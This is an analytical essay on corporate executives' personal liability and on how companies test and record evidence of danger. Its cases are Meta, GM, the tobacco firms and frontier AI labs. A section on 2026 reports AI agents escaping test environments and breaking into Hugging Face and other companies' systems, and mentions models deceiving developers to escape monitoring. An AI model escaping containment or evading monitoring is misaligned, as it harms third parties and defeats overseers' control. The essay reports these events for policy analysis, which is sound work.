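In *No Walk in the Park* (2022), defense lawyers Wasserstein and Ellison responded to Daval and colleagues' call for more prosecutions. They accept punishing a company that lacks the staff and systems to make safe products, since a company can act only through its people. They object to prosecuting individuals who were neither involved in the violation nor aware of it, because a crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. The law firm WilmerHale describes the offense as "being in the wrong position at the wrong time." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in the DeCosters' appeal that the Constitution may allow a fine but not prison.

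Defenders reply that nobody has to become an officer. The Supreme Court wrote in *Park* that the duty is demanding but "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" from people who choose to run such businesses. Daval and colleagues add that the risk should fall on executives who profit from selling medicines, not on patients. In the Eighth Circuit's view, an officer is punished for her own failure to prevent the violation, not for somebody else's crime. The law scholar Boozang defends the doctrine for egregious cases, such as a compounding pharmacy with dangerous laboratory conditions.

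I find the defenders more persuasive when an officer had clear signs of trouble and the power to look into them, as the DeCosters did. The critics have a stronger case when the only sign would have come from a test that neither the law nor ordinary practice required.

Wasserstein and Ellison also describe how the doctrine could discourage candid records, although they raise it as a point about prosecutors' power. Whenever the government charges an executive with the felony, a jury that doubts her intent can still convict her of the misdemeanor. A jury acquitted two executives of Acclarent, which sold a sinus device, of felonies but convicted them of misdemeanors. An alarming memo that persuades prosecutors to bring the case can therefore hurt an executive even if the jury accepts her explanation of it.

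Federal policy on cooperation may increase that fear. Under a 2015 Justice Department memo that Cooper describes, a company seeking credit for cooperating had to identify everyone responsible and hand over the relevant facts, including facts its lawyers had learned in interviews. The official who wrote the memo said, "We're not going to let corporations plead ignorance." The policy gave companies a strong reason to investigate after something had gone wrong, but it also gave executives a reason to want less evidence to exist.

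No published study appears to have measured whether the doctrine changes how much companies test or how candidly they record what they find. Daval and colleagues counted prosecutions and did not study company behavior. They argue that serious misconduct is too common for the threat to be deterring much, but that is only an impression without an estimate of how much misconduct there would be otherwise. The rarity of prosecution also weakens the critics' prediction that the doctrine discourages testing, because a threat too remote to stop illegal marketing is probably too remote to stop many safety tests.

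### The retreat from strict liability

Since 2025 the federal government has moved further toward charging only people who acted knowingly. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "overcriminalization" in federal regulations. The law firm Faegre Drinker expected the order to make the FDA less willing to refer cases without proof of intent, but was unsure what would happen to the doctrine itself. HHS announced a policy on criminal referrals that June, according to Reed Smith.

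In May 2026 HHS published a list of the criminal offenses in its regulations. Of the FDA's 14 entries, seven impose strict liability, and the other seven require an earlier conviction or intent to defraud or mislead. HHS said that criminal enforcement should prioritize intentional, knowing or willful misconduct, and that it would consider alternatives to strict liability where appropriate.

Inspectors found dangerous bacteria at a Michigan plant run by the infant formula maker Abbott. Four babies who had drunk Abbott formula fell ill, and two died. *Mr. Abbott, You Are Not Going to Jail After All* (Marler, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that prosecutors spent years on a criminal case and considered charging at least one individual. Senior officials closed the case in favor of a civil settlement. A spokeswoman said the department "does not believe in regulation by prosecution."

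Marler, a lawyer who has long campaigned on food safety, believes that fear of prosecution kept food executives careful. He offers no data, and he isn't neutral.

Prosecutions have not stopped altogether. In October 2026 Gary Becker, who owned and ran ScriptSourcing, pleaded guilty to causing misbranded drugs to enter interstate commerce, according to the Department of Justice's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026). But an owner who runs his own company is much easier to prosecute than a senior officer of a large one. If prosecutors follow the priorities HHS has set, the senior officer will be safer the less she has heard, even though Congress has not changed the offense.

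## How Meta, General Motors and tobacco firms handled damaging research

Courts, regulators and whistleblowers have occasionally exposed enough of a company's files to show how its managers and lawyers handled evidence of danger. The main recent example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes virtual-reality (VR) headsets. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, including findings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image. Meta's researchers had written candidly, and journalists and senators quoted them against the company. Several current and former employees say that Meta then gave its lawyers much more control over what researchers could study and write.

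### Research on children in virtual reality

Six whistleblowers made allegations about Meta public on September 8, 2025. A week later, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) summarized them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. According to the senators, a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. They wrote that members of the legal department monitored research on teenagers' safety, altered or stopped some of it, limited who could see it and used legal privilege to conceal it. They also wrote that researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting.

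*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage's written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gives a more detailed account. Savage was Meta's lead and only researcher on young people's use of VR. She says a lawyer reviewed everything she wrote for anyone but her manager. Lawyers rejected some subjects as too "sensitive" or "risky," including the kinds of harm children were experiencing in VR. They also edited survey questions, removed findings from reports or made them vaguer, and controlled who could read the reports.

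Meta was then planning to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and Savage wanted to study children aged 10 to 12. She says her lawyer took several months to suggest a way to do it, and that the legal department never allowed it. She turned to public app-store reviews instead and found accounts of children being harmed. Meta later told The Washington Post that such reviews do not reliably show users' ages. Savage had not used them to determine ages, but a company that blocks a proper study can more easily dismiss the remaining evidence.

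The senators wrote that Meta's lawyers had refused some studies partly to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on the platform. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but it covers a general-audience service only if the operator actually knows that a user is a child. A study that counted children on the platform could have given Meta legal duties that it could otherwise deny having. The lawyers' reported reason fits the economic models of knowledge-based liability.

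Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told jurors in August 2026 that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 on Instagram, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026).

### Meta's replies

Meta told The Washington Post that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." It said that lawyers ordinarily advise researchers on privilege but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead. A spokesman added that Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its VR platforms since 2022.

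Savage does not claim that Meta gave up safety research in VR, and that number is good evidence that it didn't. She objects that Meta did not necessarily carry out every study it approved. It approved her Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' real ages, and then dropped it. Meta says it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved the project. The total also doesn't show how many of the studies concerned children, whether researchers could report their findings frankly, or whether Meta avoided the questions most likely to produce bad answers.

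Meta and Savage may both be partly right about who was in charge. Research leaders could have had the final say, as Meta maintains, and still have told their staff to defer to the lawyers, as Savage says they often did. Neither group would then feel fully responsible for stopping a study, because the lawyers could say they had only given advice and the research leaders could say they had followed it.

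Meta's motives are especially hard to judge when privacy law gives it a reason to delete data. The researchers described a deletion after an interview in Germany, in which a mother and her elder son talked about a younger child's use of the headset. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said such a deletion would have been meant to comply with laws on data collected from children without a parent's consent. Savage says the mother had consented and those laws did not apply, because nobody interviewed the younger child or recorded anything that identified him.

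### The crime-fraud exception

Legal privilege normally keeps a lawyer's advice about research secret. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud. In Washington, D.C., the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system," and an opponent has to show only probable cause.

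The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company broke the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. They contained messages among researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described them in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, signed October 23, 2025.

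In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the passages. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation the researchers planned to give to Meta's executives on the harmful content teenagers see. Changes to that presentation could have affected what the executives learned, as well as what a court might later read.

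Williams ruled that the exception applied and gave Meta a week to produce the documents. But she found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice. The documents were also secondhand evidence, recording what researchers understood the lawyers to have told them. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she accused the company of trying to recharacterize the messages by "sleight of hand."

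Two California judges considered the same four documents that month and reached the opposite conclusion. Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026) explains the reasoning of the federal judge, Peter Kang. Legal advice to destroy evidence can lose its privilege, but Meta still had the earlier versions of everything the lawyers had commented on. In one instance, researchers discussed changing a study proposal but left the wording as it was. In another, the text of a slide presentation did change. Kang kept the legal advice secret but ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after it, so that the states suing Meta could see the changes. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he did much the same in May 2026, in a dispute over lawyers' advice to alter a slide deck.

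The other ruling came from a state court in Los Angeles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes the judge's view that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it. The company loses this protection if it destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may still tell a jury that the research changed direction or stayed unpublished, but they can't see the advice behind those decisions.

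In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders. The court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so its refusal was not an endorsement of her reasoning.

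Under the California rulings, a lawyer may lose the privilege by telling researchers to delete a bad result, but not by talking them out of the study beforehand. The willful blindness doctrine likewise makes it safer never to start a test. Williams's approach also covers advice to block research, so it does more to discourage strategic ignorance. The Chamber and NetChoice object that it could expose almost any advice on reducing legal risk, because such advice often makes a case harder to prove. They have a point about the breadth of her reasoning, but advice to drop a safety study because regulators might read it does little to serve one of the privilege's main purposes, helping companies obey the law.

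### Internal research in the 2026 trials

The states' case against Meta reached a jury in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says the states relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. Béjar, a witness, has accused Meta of ignoring internal research on harm, according to Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm* (2026).

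Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on rival companies accepting similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. EPIC mentions a New Mexico judgment of nearly $1 billion against the company earlier that month.

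Another company's lawyer might conclude from this that not studying harm is safer, but a lack of research can be damaging too. The Oakland jurors also heard Béjar accuse Meta of avoiding the facts about younger children. They never reached a verdict, and nobody can say which kind of evidence would have hurt Meta more.

The litigation also showed how widely Meta claimed attorney-client privilege. The judge raised concerns about these claims before approving the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In another hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," the abbreviation lawyers use when they withhold a document. A judge ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims over 300 documents (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge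 Told*).

Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents to check whether the company is keeping its promises, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see them. But Meta's lawyers will have less control over what the auditor writes than they had over the company's own researchers.

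Only Meta stood to pay in the states' case. State Attorneys General and Meta's *Joint Letter Brief on Meta's Response to State Attorneys Generals' Request* (2025) lists four defendants, all Meta companies. Some families suing Meta also tried to hold Zuckerberg personally liable for concealing harm, but the judge dismissed those claims in 2024. The researchers' allegations therefore show what a firm may do to limit its own liability. Zuckerberg's large personal stake in Meta's share price gave him a reason to protect the company whether or not he could be sued himself.

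### General Motors' words to avoid

The Chamber and NetChoice argue that lawyers often help employees write more accurately. They cite an article for company lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that an employee who writes "this is negligence," even in notes, can create a smoking gun. That advice is reasonable because engineers are not usually qualified to decide what is negligent, but General Motors (GM) went beyond it.

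In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. During its inquiry, the US road safety regulator published a 2008 GM training presentation that listed dozens of words for staff to avoid in writing. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap," "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus," but also "safety," "problem" and "defect." Employees were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect."

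Engineers can describe a problem without the phrase "rolling sarcophagus," but words like "defect" and "safety" help readers judge how urgently to act. US law requires a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect. Anton Valukas, an outside lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, found that engineers had treated the switch as a matter of customer convenience, which helps explain why they took years to fix it. They made that mistake several years before the presentation, so the presentation did not cause it. Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

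GM paid a $35 million civil penalty in 2014 and $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case. It dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged no individuals. As at Meta, the legal risk that employees considered when choosing their words seems to have been mainly to the company.

### Tobacco research under lawyers

Tobacco companies used all three feared responses for decades. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major cigarette makers had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that their lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted scientific papers, destroyed documents and made baseless claims of privilege.

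In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company stopped him from publishing the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. He described the research to Congress in 1994.

The tobacco industry's lawyers eventually failed to keep its research secret. In a lawsuit brought by Minnesota, a judge applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege and ordered the companies to release about 39,000 documents, which became public in 1998. By then, the companies had withheld some of this research for decades, while the people it might have warned kept smoking.

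The tobacco companies also paid for this in a 1998 settlement with 46 states, worth about $206 billion over 25 years, and they passed much of the cost on to smokers through higher prices. Seven chief executives had sworn to Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated whether they had lied but never charged them.

### Which cases become public

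The firm was the main target in all three cases, so executives' fear of prison is evidently not necessary for a company to suppress research. The cases can't show whether personal liability would have made things worse, because none of them offers a comparison with similar managers under a different rule. A GM manager facing prison might have discouraged notes even more strongly, or might have demanded a written answer about the switch.

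These cases also don't show how common suppression is. They became public because someone kept or copied the records. Meta's document system had saved earlier drafts, Meta researchers gave material to Congress, and a paralegal had copied thousands of pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Successful suppression would leave much less to find, especially if the firm never began the study or had investigators report only by telephone, as some companies have done after a data breach. Court files therefore probably overrepresent edited reports relative to reports that were never written, so we can't use them to determine which of the three feared responses is the most common.

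Candid firms are also missing from the record. If a carmaker had found a bad switch in testing, called it a defect and replaced it before selling any cars, nobody would have had a reason to sue, and its engineers' memos would have stayed in its own files.

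## AI executives' legal exposure and how their laboratories treat evidence of danger

Food and drug executives can in theory go to prison for violations they knew nothing about. Executives at frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, face no comparable law. Three US states have passed safety laws for these companies, but the penalties related to danger apply to the companies, not their executives.

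### What California, New York and Illinois punish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, such as the risk that their model will help someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results.

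The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is an engrossed bill, a version that came before the final act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a safety violation | The developer | The developer | The developer |
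| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Particular tests required | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

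New York and Illinois each have one penalty that could in principle reach an individual. Both states can penalize "any person," defined to include individuals, $1,000 a day for running a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement or for failing to correct a false one. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so an executive could at most be penalized for failing to provide or correct that information. New York's text also calls the offender "the entity," which suggests that its legislators had companies in mind.

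These laws require developers to disclose information and to run whatever tests they have promised. A framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the tests. Each law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so skipping a promised weapons evaluation is a violation. A cautious developer might therefore promise less. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

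Knowledge still matters under these laws. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts running when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may never have to report. The Federal Aviation Administration's deadline for pilots, by contrast, starts when the pilot knew or should have known. California's rule on false statements is better designed because it excuses a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. An honest assurance with no testing behind it could still cost the company money.

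The Illinois audit goes furthest toward creating a record that the company does not write. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor sees unredacted material, describes any important departures from the rules and assesses whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The company may restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from removing documents. The bill requires the lead auditor, but no executive, to sign the report.

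Incident reports to the state and assessments of a laboratory's internal use of its models are exempt from public-records requests. The exemption does not mention discovery, so a plaintiff might still obtain the company's copies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act and New York's law also bars private suits. But both acts leave other legal duties in place, so an injured person could sue for negligence and quote the company's published risk summary against it.

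### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California came closer to personal liability in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. An earlier draft would have required developers to certify to a new state agency every year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign, according to the legislative site LegiPlex.

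Opponents of SB 1047 said executives could go to prison for honest mistakes. The industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison and that this threat would drive developers out of the state. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the idea that developers could be jailed merely for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software.

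Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that a wrong prediction about a model would not count as perjury, because perjury in California requires a person to state something she knows to be false. Prosecutors also rarely charge perjury, because intent is hard to prove. Brookings considered it more reasonable to worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the bill's perjury clause.

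Wiener removed the clause on August 15, 2024. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the certification became a "statement of compliance" sent to the attorney general. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Existing law against giving false documents to public agencies would still have applied, and Brookings thought the change might make little difference.

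The early Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures are some reason to disagree. The perjury clause might have had a similar effect on AI companies for a few years, but like other rules that depend on what an officer knows, it would have put little pressure on one who had seen no bad results.

Another of the August amendments probably mattered more for testing. Anthropic had asked that the attorney general be able to sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent, and Wiener agreed. A developer that skipped a test would have paid nothing before that point, whereas the officer in the earlier numerical example faced a small fine for the missing test itself. Under the amended bill, courts would still have had to consider how well a developer had investigated risks, and developers would have had to record specific tests before releasing a model.

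Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. SB 53 became law exactly a year later, with no officer's signature in it.

### Suits that name Sam Altman

Families and state officials have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under older laws. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* names Altman as an individual and includes claims for defective design, negligence and wrongful death. Tech Justice Law Project describes a similar suit over a man who died by suicide in August 2025 after telling ChatGPT his plans. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order on coordinating several such suits, also lists Altman as a defendant.

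The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. Texas sued him and OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The suit with the most bearing on testing concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The suit claims that Altman "personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product to market" (Fortune, 2025). It also accuses Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short.

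If a court accepts this theory, both the shortened test and the rejected objection will count against the executive. She could protect herself by finishing the tests and listening to the objections, or by letting her staff know she would rather hear objections in person than by email.

No court appears to have decided whether Altman is personally liable in any of these cases. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out a suit by the son's estate, but the dispute was over a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In May a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman, but that suit was about the company's change of corporate structure, not a dangerous product (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

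In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He thinks negligence law could still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

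Even a judgment against Altman might cost him little, because OpenAI or its insurers could pay it. The suits are about harm to particular users and the people around them, so they give him a reason to care how ChatGPT treats a person in distress, but much less reason to change how OpenAI tests whether a model could help make a weapon.

### Bills in Congress

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

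A ban like this could make evaluations legally risky for executives. A test showing that a model was close to superintelligence might be the best evidence against the executive who ordered its training. If prosecutors had to prove that she knew what she was building, she would have a strong reason not to run the test. The bill partly avoids this problem by creating an agency that would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, so she would not control all the evidence.

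The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much milder. Slabe says it would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, and he mentions no penalties for individuals. He thinks better reporting rules would help but could not mark conduct as wrongful, so he also wants a criminal offense.

### Tsetis's case for personal exposure

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, argues that personal liability would make AI executives look harder for danger. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he writes that a leader can learn what to test from a checklist, while "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list." He says a leader who is personally exposed makes sure that problems reach her early and that nobody plays them down, and is more willing to delay a launch.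 In his view, corporate fines are too small relative to the companies' worth to have this effect.

He makes a good point about the checklist, because a law can require only the tests its drafters have thought of, and AI models keep gaining abilities that nobody listed. But his evidence is his own experience at one company, in an industry where the responsible corporate officer doctrine applies but prosecutors seldom use it.

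Tsetis wants consequences for executives who release systems they know to be seriously risky, ignore their safety teams' warnings, hide problems or underfund those teams, but not for every failure. The first three are forms of knowledge-based liability, which protects an executive who made sure that no warning reached her. Only the rule against underfunding would apply to her, and it may be the most useful part of his proposal.

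Tsetis has invested in Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies, but it is hard to say which way this should bias him. Personal penalties might slow the companies down, but executives would pay those penalties, while investors bear the cost of corporate fines. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of fines on employees, the firm's owners could even end up better off.

He also mentions an accord that leaders of several of the biggest AI companies signed at the White House in late September 2026. They committed to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. The accord is voluntary, as he points out, so an executive who ignores it breaks no law.

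### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at least one other company. According to Slabe, OpenAI published a postmortem on August 26 that called the episode a "warning shot" and described several ways the agents had misbehaved. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, also examined the incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

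Anthropic responded by reviewing its own past tests. By late August it had disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed when they happened. Its test environments had not been sealed off from the internet, which it blamed on a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure that month.

Anthropic's review is the clearest case in the 2026 record of a laboratory looking for bad news about itself. The company chose to search its records of the old tests. Had it been mainly worried about liability, it could have left them alone with little risk under the willful blindness doctrine, because it had no particular reason to think that an intrusion was highly probable. But it had other reasons to look, including the chance that, after OpenAI's breach, one of the hacked companies would find the traces first.

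The new state laws may not have required any of this. Slabe cites an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, which found that the laws arguably did not require the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

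OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company apparently knew for months and disclosed the incident only after independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards. In late September it alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by its agents.

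Critics also objected that OpenAI gave the outside investigators too little access and too little time, six days, for the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators still wrote their own account.

### Subpoenas and a federal inquiry

Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI over the summer, and Alabama subpoenaed the company on August 24. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena around the start of October in a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Around the same time, the FTC opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot also mentions a Senate probe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility, but he announced no action against individuals.

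These inquiries are mainly about the companies, but they may have created the most serious personal risk that AI executives now face. An executive at OpenAI or Anthropic who hid a relevant incident from the FTC could face a charge like the one against Joe Sullivan at Uber, regardless of what AI laws require.

That risk discourages hiding and destroying evidence. More than a dozen attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. The inquiries and the request give an executive little reason to create new evidence by running another test, and both may make her more careful about what she writes.

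### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

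Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that Korbak tried to follow rules the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to end that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

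OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about both what the researchers did and whether the policies were clear. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not said publicly what the researchers shared or with whom, so outsiders could not settle the dispute. A lawyer Nolan quotes doubted that any whistleblower law would protect researchers who shared such information with a private group.

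The dismissals may discourage candor even if OpenAI was right. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. Korbak and colleagues have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since employees who don't know what is allowed will probably share less. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

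If their account is right, employees risked the most by being candid in 2026, because they could lose their jobs. A law that threatens executives with prison would not remove that risk, and might increase it if executives came to see well-informed staff as potential witnesses.

David Robinson also left OpenAI that autumn over safety concerns. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told NPR the "culture is broken" there. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that he had led the writing of the company's safety reports and that OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls. His complaint carries weight because of that job, but it is too general to show that anyone altered a finding.

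### Signs of the three feared responses

AI executives have had little personal liability to fear, so we can't attribute their laboratories' openness or secrecy in 2026 to it. Bad publicity, state inquiries into the companies, the chance that a hacked company would go public first, and the consciences of the staff are all more likely explanations. The laboratories' behavior that year is more useful as a baseline for judging a future liability rule, because the risk then fell mostly on the firm.

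There is no good evidence that laboratories tested less. Nobody has published a yearly count of dangerous-capability evaluations or a measure of how thorough they were. OpenAI let SecureBio test unreleased models in April 2026, and was running its own tests when its agents reached Hugging Face. The claim that OpenAI cut testing short in 2024 comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that the company did so because it was rushing to release a product, not because it wanted to avoid finding evidence of danger.

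The intrusions give executives another reason to test less, one that the economic models leave out. In 2026 the tests themselves did the damage, so an executive who cancels a risky evaluation can now say she is protecting the public. Sealing the test environment properly would be a better response. There is no public sign so far that any laboratory has dropped such tests.

Whistleblowers say lawyers directed research at Meta, but there is no public evidence that lawyers directed evaluations at OpenAI or Anthropic. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and the outsiders it had let in both published accounts, contrary to what breach lawyers usually advise.

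This is only weak reassurance, because privileged work is hard to see from outside and OpenAI may have had a second, confidential investigation. Lawyers will probably become more involved anyway, now that the company has subpoenas to answer.

The evidence on candor is mixed, and most of it concerns what OpenAI told the public. The words "warning shot" suggest candor, since a breach lawyer would probably have struck them out. But the company reportedly kept quiet about the German wiki for months. Somebody inside evidently knew, so the company had collected the evidence but failed to disclose it. Its silence doesn't show how frankly staff had described the incident to each other.

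Finding out whether internal reports have become blander would require comparing early drafts with final versions, as two courts did with Meta's research. No such comparison exists for a frontier laboratory's safety tests. The suits against Altman might produce one if they reach discovery and OpenAI has kept the drafts.

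## Designing personal liability so that executives still test and record candidly

AI executives face little personal liability today, so legislators who want to impose it can still choose which conduct to punish. Seven choices affect whether an executive would test for danger and record the results honestly. No legislature has tried all seven together on AI laboratories, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

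### Compulsory tests

An officer who can lawfully skip a test can avoid evidence of danger without hiding anything. A duty to run specified evaluations removes that option, and it can be enforced regardless of her reasons for skipping one. Slabe opposes strict criminal liability for harm caused by an AI system, but accepts that regulators could penalize a laboratory for releasing a model without a required audit, whatever anyone knew or intended.

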